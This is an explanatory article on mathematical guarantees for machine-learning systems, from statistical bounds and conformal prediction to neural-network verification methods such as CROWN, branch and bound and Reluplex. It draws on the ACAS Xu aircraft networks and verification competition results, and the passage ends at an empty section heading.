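# Guarantees about machine-learning systems: proofs, statistical bounds and predictions for single inputs

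## What does a guarantee about a learned system say?

A machine-learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than from rules written by its developers. The developers choose a general form of calculation, usually a neural network (layers of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights), and run a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. These systems label medical images, help aircraft avoid collisions and, in the case of large language models, write text and code. A system that is right nearly all the time can still be wrong on a particular input, with no sign of the error in its output.

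A guarantee is a claim about a learned system's behaviour that rests on a mathematical argument. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), a survey of research on robots, vehicles and other computer-controlled machines, defines a guarantee as a falsifiable property of a deployed system in its environment, derived from a theoretical or computational analysis. This definition includes proofs that cover every input in some set, statistical bounds on how often a system fails, and statements about a single output. Everyday phrases such as "verified" or "99% accurate" do not distinguish between these kinds of guarantee.

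### Why the usual check against a design is missing

Engineers who build safety-critical software start from requirements. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires them to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to the requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with AI governance, argues that a neural network breaks this chain because its closest equivalent to source code is the training process and the weights, and the requirements document specifies neither. Aviation regulators describe the same difficulty. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), from the US regulator, the FAA, points out that conventional assurance techniques assume a designer can explain every aspect of the design. Its European counterpart, EASA (2026), adds that nobody can separate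 a model's behaviour from the data and the learning process that produced it.

A second gap lies in the requirements. Correct output has a short, exact definition for a sorting routine, but not for a classifier that decides whether a photograph shows a pedestrian. Training examples stand in for the missing definition, and there would be little reason to train a network if someone could write one. Security evaluators face the same problem. In product certification, a claim is typically a list of items, such as cipher suites and key sizes, that the tester checks one by one, but a learned component's behaviour is a function over a vast space of inputs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how such evaluations fail, treats it as an open question what a security requirement for a classifier should assert.

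Once training ends and the weights stay fixed, an ordinary image classifier computes one definite function, and the same image gets the same label, apart from small numerical differences between machines. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* therefore goes too far for such a classifier when it argues that a trained network fails to give the same output for the same input. The link between what people wanted and what the function does is still statistical, but mathematicians can prove theorems about the function itself. The FAA separates "learned" AI, which its designer froze before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation. A proof about one set of weights does not carry over to the next, so a guarantee that rests on it lasts only until the weights change.

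### The parts of a guarantee

A complete guarantee has five parts: a property, an object that has the property, the inputs covered, the assumptions, and a confidence level. Published claims often omit one or two.

A specification is a precise statement of the property that a system or an output must have. In proofs about neural networks, it usually pairs a condition on the input with a condition on the output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives the general form: for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds, where f is the network, P is the input condition and Q is the output condition. A verifier is a program that tries either to prove such a statement or to find a counterexample. In a small example from the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), f returns its input unchanged, the input must lie within 0.1 of 1, and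 the output must be at least 1. The input 0.99 is in the allowed range, but its output is also 0.99, which is less than 1, so the property is false and 0.99 is a counterexample.

Many properties that people care about are hard to treat this way. A proof can establish that a text-generating procedure samples exactly from the intended distribution, but the quality of a language model's answers depends on features of the data that nobody fully understands, and *AutoAssumption* (2026) concludes that only a benchmark can measure that quality. Safety requirements are hard to specify because they are scattered across regulations, incident reports and unspoken expectations, a problem that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls the "specification bottleneck". Statistical guarantees partly avoid this problem by using human labels to define the right answer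 in each case.

The same wording in a guarantee can refer to a mathematical function, to the software that computes it on a particular machine, or to a whole service with cameras, databases and human operators. An EASA concept paper of March 2024 therefore distinguishes several layers: the item that contains the model, the "constituent" that adds the processing before and after it, the subsystem, and the system. A guarantee about one layer does not automatically hold for the next. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues from the history of engineering accidents that knowing every component works correctly is not enough to establish that the whole is safe, because components also interact.

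In conventional software, a guarantee can cover the wrong part of the system. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that brought down 8.5 million Windows machines. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, paraphrases the company's first analysis as saying that it had validated the code in February and released only data on the night of the outage. The weights of a learned system are also data, so validating its code does not validate them.

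A guarantee may cover every input in a set, inputs drawn at random from some source, or a single input. Sets suit proofs, but someone must describe the set mathematically, and no such description exists for the most important set, the inputs the system will meet in use. Sampling doesn't require a description, but the tester must be able to draw from the right source.

Li and colleagues distinguish an abstract guarantee, which holds for a model and the data used in its design, from an operational guarantee, which holds for the real system in its real surroundings. The operational guarantee follows from the abstract one if certain assumptions about the deployment are true. If an assumption is false, the theorem is still correct but no longer supports any conclusion about the deployed system.

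Guarantees based on samples usually assume that the cases are either i.i.d. or exchangeable. Cases are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when each one is drawn separately from the same distribution, like rolls of one die. Exchangeability is a weaker condition, which requires only that the cases' joint distribution not depend on their order. If a tester draws a thousand photographs at random from a box of ten thousand without putting any back, the draws are not independent, since each one changes what is left, but they are exchangeable, since the same thousand were equally likely to come out in any order. Consecutive frames from a moving car's camera are typically neither i.i.d. nor exchangeable, because each frame resembles the one before.

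Researchers do not always state their assumptions. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. Over half of the labels they assigned concerned modelling, while sensing and perception together made up 8.5%. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare, even though these systems commonly use them. The papers are a selection, so the shares are indicative only, but they suggest that readers will often have to work out for themselves what a guarantee assumes about the network.

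A guarantee based on a sample includes a **confidence level**, because the sample may by chance be unrepresentative. The confidence level is the probability, over repeated draws of the sample, that the procedure gives a true bound. An upper bound on the failure rate that holds with a stated confidence level is called a PAC bound, short for "probably approximately correct".

A proof normally has no confidence level. Instead, relying on it means trusting the verifier. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it accepts. A verifier that returns "unknown" whenever a problem is hard can still be sound, though it is incomplete. Definitions of soundness vary slightly. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's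 counterexamples to be genuine, whereas the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) allows a sound verifier to raise false alarms as long as it misses no violation.

### Three guarantees about one classifier

Suppose a network sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Each photograph has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, and each value lies between 0 and 1 in steps of 1/255. Here are three things its developers might truthfully claim:

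- *Robustness:* no change of up to 2/255 per pixel value alters the prediction for this image.
- *Error rate:* with 95% confidence, the classifier mislabels at most 1% of images from this source.
- *Coverage:* the prediction set for this image comes from a procedure that captures the true label 90% of the time.

The robustness claim is an instance of local robustness, the property that a prediction stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. The distance here is tiny to the eye, but each of the 150,528 colour values can take up to five levels, so the number of possible images has more than 105,000 digits, too many to test one by one. A verifier covers them all together, for instance by bound propagation, which calculates limits on what each layer of the network can output. The error-rate claim comes from counting mistakes on a labelled random sample and calculating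 a confidence interval, a range for the true rate that allows for chance. The coverage claim comes from conformal prediction, which replaces the single label with a set of candidate labels and uses a calibration set (labelled cases kept out of training) to decide how large the sets must be.

| | Robustness | Error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | The label stays the same | At most 1% of labels are wrong | The set contains the true label |
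| Object | The network as a mathematical function | The classifier as the testers ran it | The classifier plus the set-building procedure |
| Inputs | Every image within 2/255 of this one | Random images from the source | The next image from the source |
| Assumptions | The verifier is sound; the deployed software matches the function | Test and future images are i.i.d.; the labels are right | The new image and the calibration images are exchangeable; the labels are right |
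| Confidence | None needed | 95%, over draws of the test sample | No separate level; the 90% averages over calibration sets and new images |

None of these guarantees implies another. A robust prediction can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every photograph "cat" is perfectly robust, since no change to any pixel alters its prediction, but its error rate is high on any source where cats are scarce. If its prediction set is always "cat" alone, its coverage is equally poor.

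A low error rate does not guarantee robustness. A classifier can be right on 99.5% of the images from a source, yet a particular image may be so close to the border between two categories that changing a few pixels by 1/255 changes its classification. The source may almost never produce the altered image, in which case misclassifying it has almost no effect on the error rate.

A bound on a classifier's error rate does not by itself guarantee the coverage of prediction sets built from it, because coverage also depends on how the sets are built. If the classifier is wrong at most 1% of the time, a set containing only its predicted label contains the truth at least 99% of the time. But if the procedure includes only labels whose scores pass a threshold, and the threshold is so strict that one image in five gets an empty set, coverage cannot exceed 80%, however accurate the classifier is.

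A poor classifier can still achieve high coverage. Its top-scoring label could be wrong on 40% of images while its sets of ten or twenty candidates contain the correct label 90% of the time. The sets also come from unaltered images, so coverage doesn't measure the effect of small changes to the pixels.

Shaw, a software engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts the formal reasoning of traditional software engineering with the statistical foundation of generative AI, and infers that assurances about AI results can only be probabilistic. That is true of whether an answer is right when only examples define "right", but not of every property of a learned system, since the robustness claim contains no probability. Statistical guarantees are also formal, so formality is no reason to rank proof above them. A PAC bound, for example, is a theorem with premises that can be true or false.

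*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, compares worst-case and probabilistic guarantees. Worst-case guarantees hold even in extreme situations, but they are hard to obtain for large systems and need assumptions about the environment. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems, but they can miss rare events and depend on an input distribution that may not hold in practice. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) write of formal verification and conformal prediction that "neither orders the other". With the classifier, for example, someone worried about tampering with one image needs the robustness claim, while someone estimating next month's workload of corrections needs the error rate.

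### Confidence in a procedure and the chance that an answer is right

The percentages in these claims are easy to misread. Suppose a hundred laboratories each test the same classifier on a fresh sample and publish a 95% confidence bound on its error rate. On average, at least 95 of the bounds will be true, but no laboratory can tell from its own report whether its bound is one of them. The 95% describes the method they all used, not the probability that a given label is correct. Strictly, it is not the probability that the error rate is below 1% either, because the error rate is a fixed number, and assigning it a probability would require a further assumption about which rates were plausible before the test.

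The 1% and the 90% are averages of another kind, taken over images. A marginal guarantee holds on average over all inputs from a distribution, while a conditional guarantee holds within a stated group of inputs or, at the limit, for each single input. Suppose 80% of the photographs were taken during the day and 20% at night, and the prediction sets contain the true label for 95% of the day images but only 70% of the night images. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, as promised. For night photographs, however, the risk that the set misses the true label is 30%, three times the overall rate of 10%.

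The gap between average coverage and the chance that a particular output is right is widest for a procedure that ignores the photograph. Suppose it randomly returns the full list of a thousand categories 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. Its output contains the true label 90% of the time, so the coverage claim is literally true. But once we see the output, the chance that it contains the true label is either 100% or zero.

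## How is a property of a neural network proved?

Most verifiers work with simple specifications. The allowed inputs x form a box X, which gives each input a lower and an upper limit, and the condition on the output f(x) is linear, meaning that some weighted sum of the outputs must stay above or below a fixed number. Local robustness has this form. If a classifier labels an image "cat", the verifier must show that the "cat" score stays above the score for every other label throughout the box around the image. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives examples of properties that compare two calculations, such as that a loan decision stays the same when only the applicant's gender changes, or that a small network always picks the same label as the large one it replaces.

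Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, put such conditions into a common form. They add the condition to the network as extra layers, so that the new output is a single number that is positive exactly when the condition holds. Verification then becomes the optimisation problem of determining whether the smallest value of that number over the box is positive. The usual optimisation methods don't solve this problem. Gradient descent, for instance, can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist, because it can stop at a point that is lowest only among its neighbours.

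### A small network with two unknown signs

The main methods are easiest to compare on one small network. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and one output:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The largest value of y is 2, which the network reaches at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, among other points. Suppose the developers want to prove that y never exceeds 3, or a stricter limit of 2.5. Both properties are true, but the second takes more work to prove.

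Apart from its ReLUs, the network only multiplies and adds. If we knew the sign of each ReLU's input, we could replace the ReLU with either z or 0, and y would become a linear function of x1 and x2. A linear function is easy to maximize over a box by setting each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative. But x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both range from −2 to 2, so both signs are unknown. Two unknown signs give four cases, and n give up to 2^n, which for 300 ReLUs is a number with 91 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids very long running times in the worst case.

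Many ReLUs have inputs that can take only one sign within the box. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call these ReLUs stable and the rest unstable. If x1 ranged only from 0.6 to 1 and x2 from −0.5 to 0.5, both sums would be at least 0.1, and y would equal 2·x1. A smaller box tends to make the proof easier because more ReLUs are stable. In a test on a classifier of handwritten digits, Tjeng and colleagues needed an average of 3.5 seconds per image when they worked out each ReLU's range using only the small changes allowed around that image, and 58 seconds when they used all possible images.

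### Bounds from intervals and straight lines

Interval propagation, the method that takes the least computation, calculates a range for each neuron from the ranges in the layer before. Here the input to each ReLU lies between −2 and 2, so each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. These bounds are sound but prove neither property. The bound of 4 is too high because interval propagation ignores that both ReLUs depend on the same inputs. The first ReLU reaches 2 only at x1 = 1, x2 = 1, and the second only at x1 = 1, x2 = −1, so they cannot both reach 2 at once.

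Linear relaxation keeps part of that information. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

because the line on the right meets the ReLU at both ends of the range and lies above it in between. With l = −2 and u = 2, the line is (z + 2)/2. Adding the lines for the two ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2

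The x2 terms cancel, and since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3. This proves the first property but leaves the second undecided. The extra 1 comes from the gap between the line and the ReLU. At x1 = x2 = 1, for example, the first line matches its ReLU, but the second ReLU has input 0 and outputs 0, while its line has height 1.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) extends this calculation to networks with many layers, using a method called CROWN. CROWN starts at the output and replaces the ReLUs of the last hidden layer with lines, which bounds the output by a linear function of the layer before. It repeats this step until the bound depends only on the inputs. For an upper bound, it uses a neuron's upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and its lower line if the coefficient is negative. The ranges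 l and u come from applying the same procedure to the earlier layers first. The method also works for smooth functions such as tanh. Zhang and colleagues bounded a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

The lower line for a ReLU can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1, and the choice of slope affects how tight the bound is. To bound y from below in the small network, a slope of 1 for both ReLUs gives y ≥ 2·x1, which can be as low as −2. A slope of 0 for both gives y ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes automatically. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains that every slope in the allowed range gives a sound bound, so a poor choice can only make the bound looser.

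Interval propagation and linear relaxation are both incomplete. When their bound is too loose, they cannot distinguish a true property from a false one.

### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound removes the looseness by dividing the problem. It bounds the output over the whole box, and if the bound is not good enough, it splits the box in two and bounds each part separately. It sets aside any part whose bound already proves the property and keeps splitting the others. To prove y ≤ 2.5 in the small network, a verifier can start with the sign of x1 + x2:

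- If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0, so y = ReLU(x1 − x2), which is at most 2. This part needs no further work.
- If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs x1 + x2. With the upper line for the second, y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which can still reach 3. The verifier splits this part again:
  - If x1 − x2 ≥ 0, then y = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
  - If x1 − x2 ≤ 0, then y = x1 + x2, which is at most 2.

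So y is at most 2 everywhere, which proves both properties. The proof needed three final cases rather than four because the first did not need to be split again. In a large network, whether the search finishes depends on avoiding splits like this.

During the search, the verifier can also run the network on particular inputs. The input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 gives y = 2, so any correct upper bound must be at least 2. If the property had been y ≤ 1.9, this input would have been a counterexample and the search could have stopped. Many verifiers look for counterexamples before attempting a proof.

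Branch and bound on ReLU signs is complete because once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU, nothing is left to approximate. If the verifier stops early, the worst bound among the remaining cases is still sound. After the first split above, that bound is 3, no better than before the split.

A verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs. Splitting x1 at 0 and then at 0.5 gives three boxes, on which linear relaxation bounds y by 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, so y ≤ 2.5 is proved. But no finite number of such splits proves y ≤ 2 with this relaxation, because the box containing the corner x1 = x2 = 1 always includes points where x1 − x2 is positive and points where it is negative. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting inputs works very well on small problems with few inputs but often fails on image networks, which have thousands of inputs. For image networks, they developed a quick rule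 for choosing which ReLU to split.

Each split also adds information that simple bound propagation ignores. In the case where x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at least 0, y equals 2·x1. Looking only at the box, a verifier would conclude that y could be as low as −2. But adding the two conditions shows that x1 cannot be negative. Wang and colleagues' method, β-CROWN, uses the conditions by subtracting a multiple β of each non-negative quantity:

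y ≥ 2·x1 − β(x1 + x2) − β(x1 − x2)

With β = 1 the right-hand side is 0, so y ≥ 0. Any non-negative β gives a sound bound, and the program searches for a good one. Earlier verifiers passed these conditions to a linear-programming solver, a general tool for optimising linear functions under linear constraints. β-CROWN runs on graphics processors, and Wang and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to a thousand times. The resulting tool, α,β-CROWN, came first in the 2026 verification competition. It still combines bound propagation with branch and bound, and it adds an exact encoding for smaller networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

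### Exact encodings for general solvers

A developer can translate the network into a form that an existing solver accepts, rather than write a special search program. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers look for values that make a logical formula true, where the formula may contain arithmetic. A ReLU with input z and output r becomes the condition that either z ≤ 0 and r = 0, or z > 0 and r = z. The developer adds the limits on the inputs and the opposite of the desired property, here y > 2.5. Any solution the solver finds is a counterexample. If it shows that there is none, the property is true. Bollig proves that an algorithm can settle every question of this kind about a ReLU network, though not necessarily quickly.

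Mixed-integer solvers optimise a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues represent each unstable ReLU by a variable a that must be 0 or 1. With l = −2 and u = 2, their constraints are

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ 2a, r ≤ z + 2(1 − a)

If a = 1, these constraints force r = z, and if a = 0, they force r = 0. Maximising the sum of the two outputs then gives exactly 2. If a could be any fraction between 0 and 1, the last two constraints would allow r to reach (z + 2)/2, which is the upper line from the linear relaxation. Mixed-integer solvers typically start by allowing such fractions and then branch on whether a is 0 or 1, so they also do branch and bound on the signs.

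| Method | Upper bound on y | y ≤ 3 | y ≤ 2.5 | Complete for ReLU networks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 4 | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Linear relaxation | 3 | Proved | Unknown | No |
| Branch and bound on signs | 2 | Proved | Proved | Yes |
| SMT encoding | None; answers yes or no | Proved | Proved | Yes |
| Mixed-integer encoding | 2 | Proved | Proved | Yes |

Complete verifiers made it possible to measure exactly what share of test images a classifier can be made to misclassify by small changes. For one digit classifier, Tjeng and colleagues considered changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They found a change that caused a misclassification for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest. An incomplete verifier would normally have left some images undecided, as a complete one does if it runs out of time.

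### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

The best-known early test of these ideas was on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, they trained 45 neural networks to replace the table, which together take up less than three megabytes. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

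Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues developed an algorithm called Reluplex to prove properties that also hold for the inputs between the simulated ones. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear constraints. Simplex gives every variable a tentative value and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as two separate variables and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function.

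For example, suppose the algorithm looks for an input to the small network that makes y at least 1.5. All values start at 0, so y is too small. The algorithm raises y to 1.5 by setting the first ReLU's output to 1.5. That output no longer matches the ReLU's input, so the algorithm raises the input to 1.5 as well, for example by setting x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5. Now x1 − x2 is 0.5, so the second ReLU must output 0.5, and y becomes 2. Every constraint holds, and the search has succeeded without considering separate cases. Katz and colleagues' program split on the sign of a ReLU's input only after that ReLU had needed five repairs. They found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the signs for all the others.

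Reluplex is complete, and Bunel and colleagues later showed that it is a special case of branch and bound. Its relaxation is loose because it replaces the sloping upper line with the flat limit r ≤ u. In the small network, y can therefore reach 4 until the first split.

On eight simple test problems with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, the mixed-integer solver Gurobi solved three, and each of four SMT solvers solved at most two. Gurobi's result was probably due in part to the encoding, in which Katz and colleagues used one very large constant M for every ReLU instead of each ReLU's actual limits. With M = 100, the fractional version of the small network would allow a single ReLU to output 51. Tjeng and colleagues later used each ReLU's own limits in a mixed-integer verifier that ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

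Katz and colleagues then tested ten properties of the aircraft networks:

| | Situation and required output | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1500 | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" does not have the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
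| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| 5 | Nearby intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |
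| 9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved |
| 10 | Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

Counted separately for each network, the results were 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts. The 41 proofs of property 1 took more than four and a half days of computing in total. The networks are still a standard benchmark, but the 2026 competition set a combined time limit of six hours for its 186 ACAS Xu problems.

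The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault in the network, whose output differed from the original table. Simulations had already suggested this, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it. Property 2 was also false, but they decided that the specification was too strict. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away, and they judged this behaviour acceptable.

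A proof covers only inputs within the property's exact limits. Property 3, which concerns head-on encounters, is limited to distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, directions within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and speeds above 960 feet per second for the intruder and 980 for the aircraft itself. None of the ten properties states that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Proving that would also require a model of how both aircraft move after the advice, and Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an analysis of that motion.

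They also tested local robustness at five points for one of the networks. For one of these points, proving that the advice stayed the same took six seconds when each input could change by up to 0.01 and about four hours when it could change by up to 0.1.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Certified training changes how developers train a network so that a verifier can later prove more about it, whereas the methods so far take a finished network as given. Ordinary training reduces the loss, a measure of error on the training examples. Robust training tries to reduce the worst loss that any allowed change to an example could cause. Calculating the exact worst loss at every step would take too much computation, so developers estimate it. In adversarial training, they search for a damaging change and train on it. Tjeng and colleagues point out that this gives a lower bound on the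 worst loss, because a more damaging change may exist. Certified training uses an upper bound, calculated with a method such as interval propagation or linear relaxation.

Training to reduce the upper bound favours weights for which the bounding method works well, such as those that leave few ReLUs unstable. The digit classifier in Tjeng and colleagues' timing test was trained this way, and the solver did not need to branch for at least half of its test images. Certified training lowers the bounds on the training examples, but a new image still needs its own proof.

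Training that penalises a network's computed bound usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs. One reason is that the penalty also applies to looseness in the bound. Suppose the small network already computes the function its developers want, and they add a penalty whenever the interval bound on y exceeds 2.5. The true maximum is 2, which meets the requirement, but the interval bound is 4. Multiplying the output by 0.625 lowers the bound to 2.5, but it also changes the output at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 from the correct value of 2 to 1.25. With linear relaxation, whose bound is 3, a factor of 0.83 would be enough, and the output would fall only to 1.67. However, tighter bounds generally take longer to calculate, and training has to calculate them repeatedly.

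Robustness and accuracy can also conflict directly. If two images with different correct labels are so close that their boxes overlap, no classifier can be both correct and robust on both, whatever bounding method its developers use. Allowing larger changes gives a stronger guarantee but usually a less accurate network, so developers have to choose the size of the allowed changes carefully.

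## How large a model can be verified, and what do the hardness results rule out?

The best public evidence on what verifiers can handle comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition in which the organisers run every tool on a shared set of problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools on 16 main-track benchmarks from the previous year.

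The organisers ran the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. It lost 150 points for each wrong answer. They then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100, which gave a benchmark with 12 problems the same weight as one with 1,080.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 2,344 out of 2,400. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second. It settled 3,108 problems and gave no wrong answers in the main track. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which wrote most of the program. Vibecheck combines known methods, including bound propagation and mixed-integer solving, with a branch-and-bound solver that its developers think may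 be new. PyRAT came third and settled 2,679 problems.

The 94% figure does not estimate how often verification would succeed in practice, because the problems were chosen for other reasons. Nearly a third of them come from one benchmark whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers). In other benchmarks, the proposers removed the easy cases. Of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN failed to settle correctly, 190 came from five image-classification benchmarks.

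An entry called SuperSimple indicates how much the advanced methods contribute. It searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if their bounds are too loose. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of the winner's total, but only 544 proofs. Most of the winner's proofs therefore seem to have needed branch and bound or other ways to tighten the bounds.

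### Why the number of parameters misleads

The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties posed for VGG16 but settled only 123 of 200 problems about two vision transformers that are about 2,000 times smaller.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Allowed variation | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
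| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | A region of flight states | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of distance, angle and speed | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Every colour value, by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | Each input from −2 to 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | From a single pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 |

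The number of parameters largely determines how long it takes to run the network once or to calculate one set of bounds. The number of cases a verifier must consider depends more on how many ReLUs are unstable, which depends on the property. If only one colour value can change, for example, the allowed images lie along a short line. Most ReLU inputs are likely to keep the same sign along that line, so even a huge network may reduce to a linear function with a few bends. Some of the VGG16 properties allow changes to only one pixel.

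A property can also be narrow even when every pixel varies. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognises an object when a robot's camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a tiny fraction of a degree. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the benchmark's 100 problems, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. A robot's camera moves much further than that in normal use, so a proof for one position covers very little of the robot's route.

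Splitting the input ranges works well when there are few inputs, which helps explain why three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. But a problem with few inputs and few parameters can still be hard. The drone benchmark tests whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable throughout a region of flight states. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 true properties in that benchmark, while no other tool proved any.

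Vision transformers are hard to verify for another reason. Their attention layers multiply varying quantities together and apply exponential functions, so fixing the sign of every ReLU's input does not make the network linear. The benchmark's proposers removed images for which a quick method could find a proof or an attack could find a counterexample. The winner's 61.5% is therefore a poor guide to the share of all images it could settle.

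The tool ACT received credit for proving all 200 transformer properties. That would be a large advance, but the result needs confirmation because the benchmark contains almost no known counterexamples. The benchmark's proposers warn that unsound verifiers may therefore go undetected. ACT settled only 49 of 200 problems on a benchmark of larger, more conventional image classifiers.

### How much robustness developers can certify

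Developers who want robust classifiers usually report certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no allowed change alters the label. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, produced six classifiers with certified training and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories.

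| Data and allowed change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

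Certified accuracy is a lower bound on how robust the classifier is, because some of the images that timed out may also be robust. The true figure lies between 66.04% and 72.62% in the first row and between 60.28% and 74.61% in the second. The ranges overlap, so the wide network could be either more or less robust than the normal one.

Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out after 1,000 seconds each, which took about 35 days of computing. Kaulen selected 60 of the tasks for the competition, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, and Vibecheck settled 33.

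On CIFAR-10, training for changes of up to 8/255 rather than 2/255 lowers the normal network's standard accuracy from 84% to 57%. Even the larger limit covers only slight shifts in each colour value. Rotating an object or changing the background can alter many values by much more.

### From images to text

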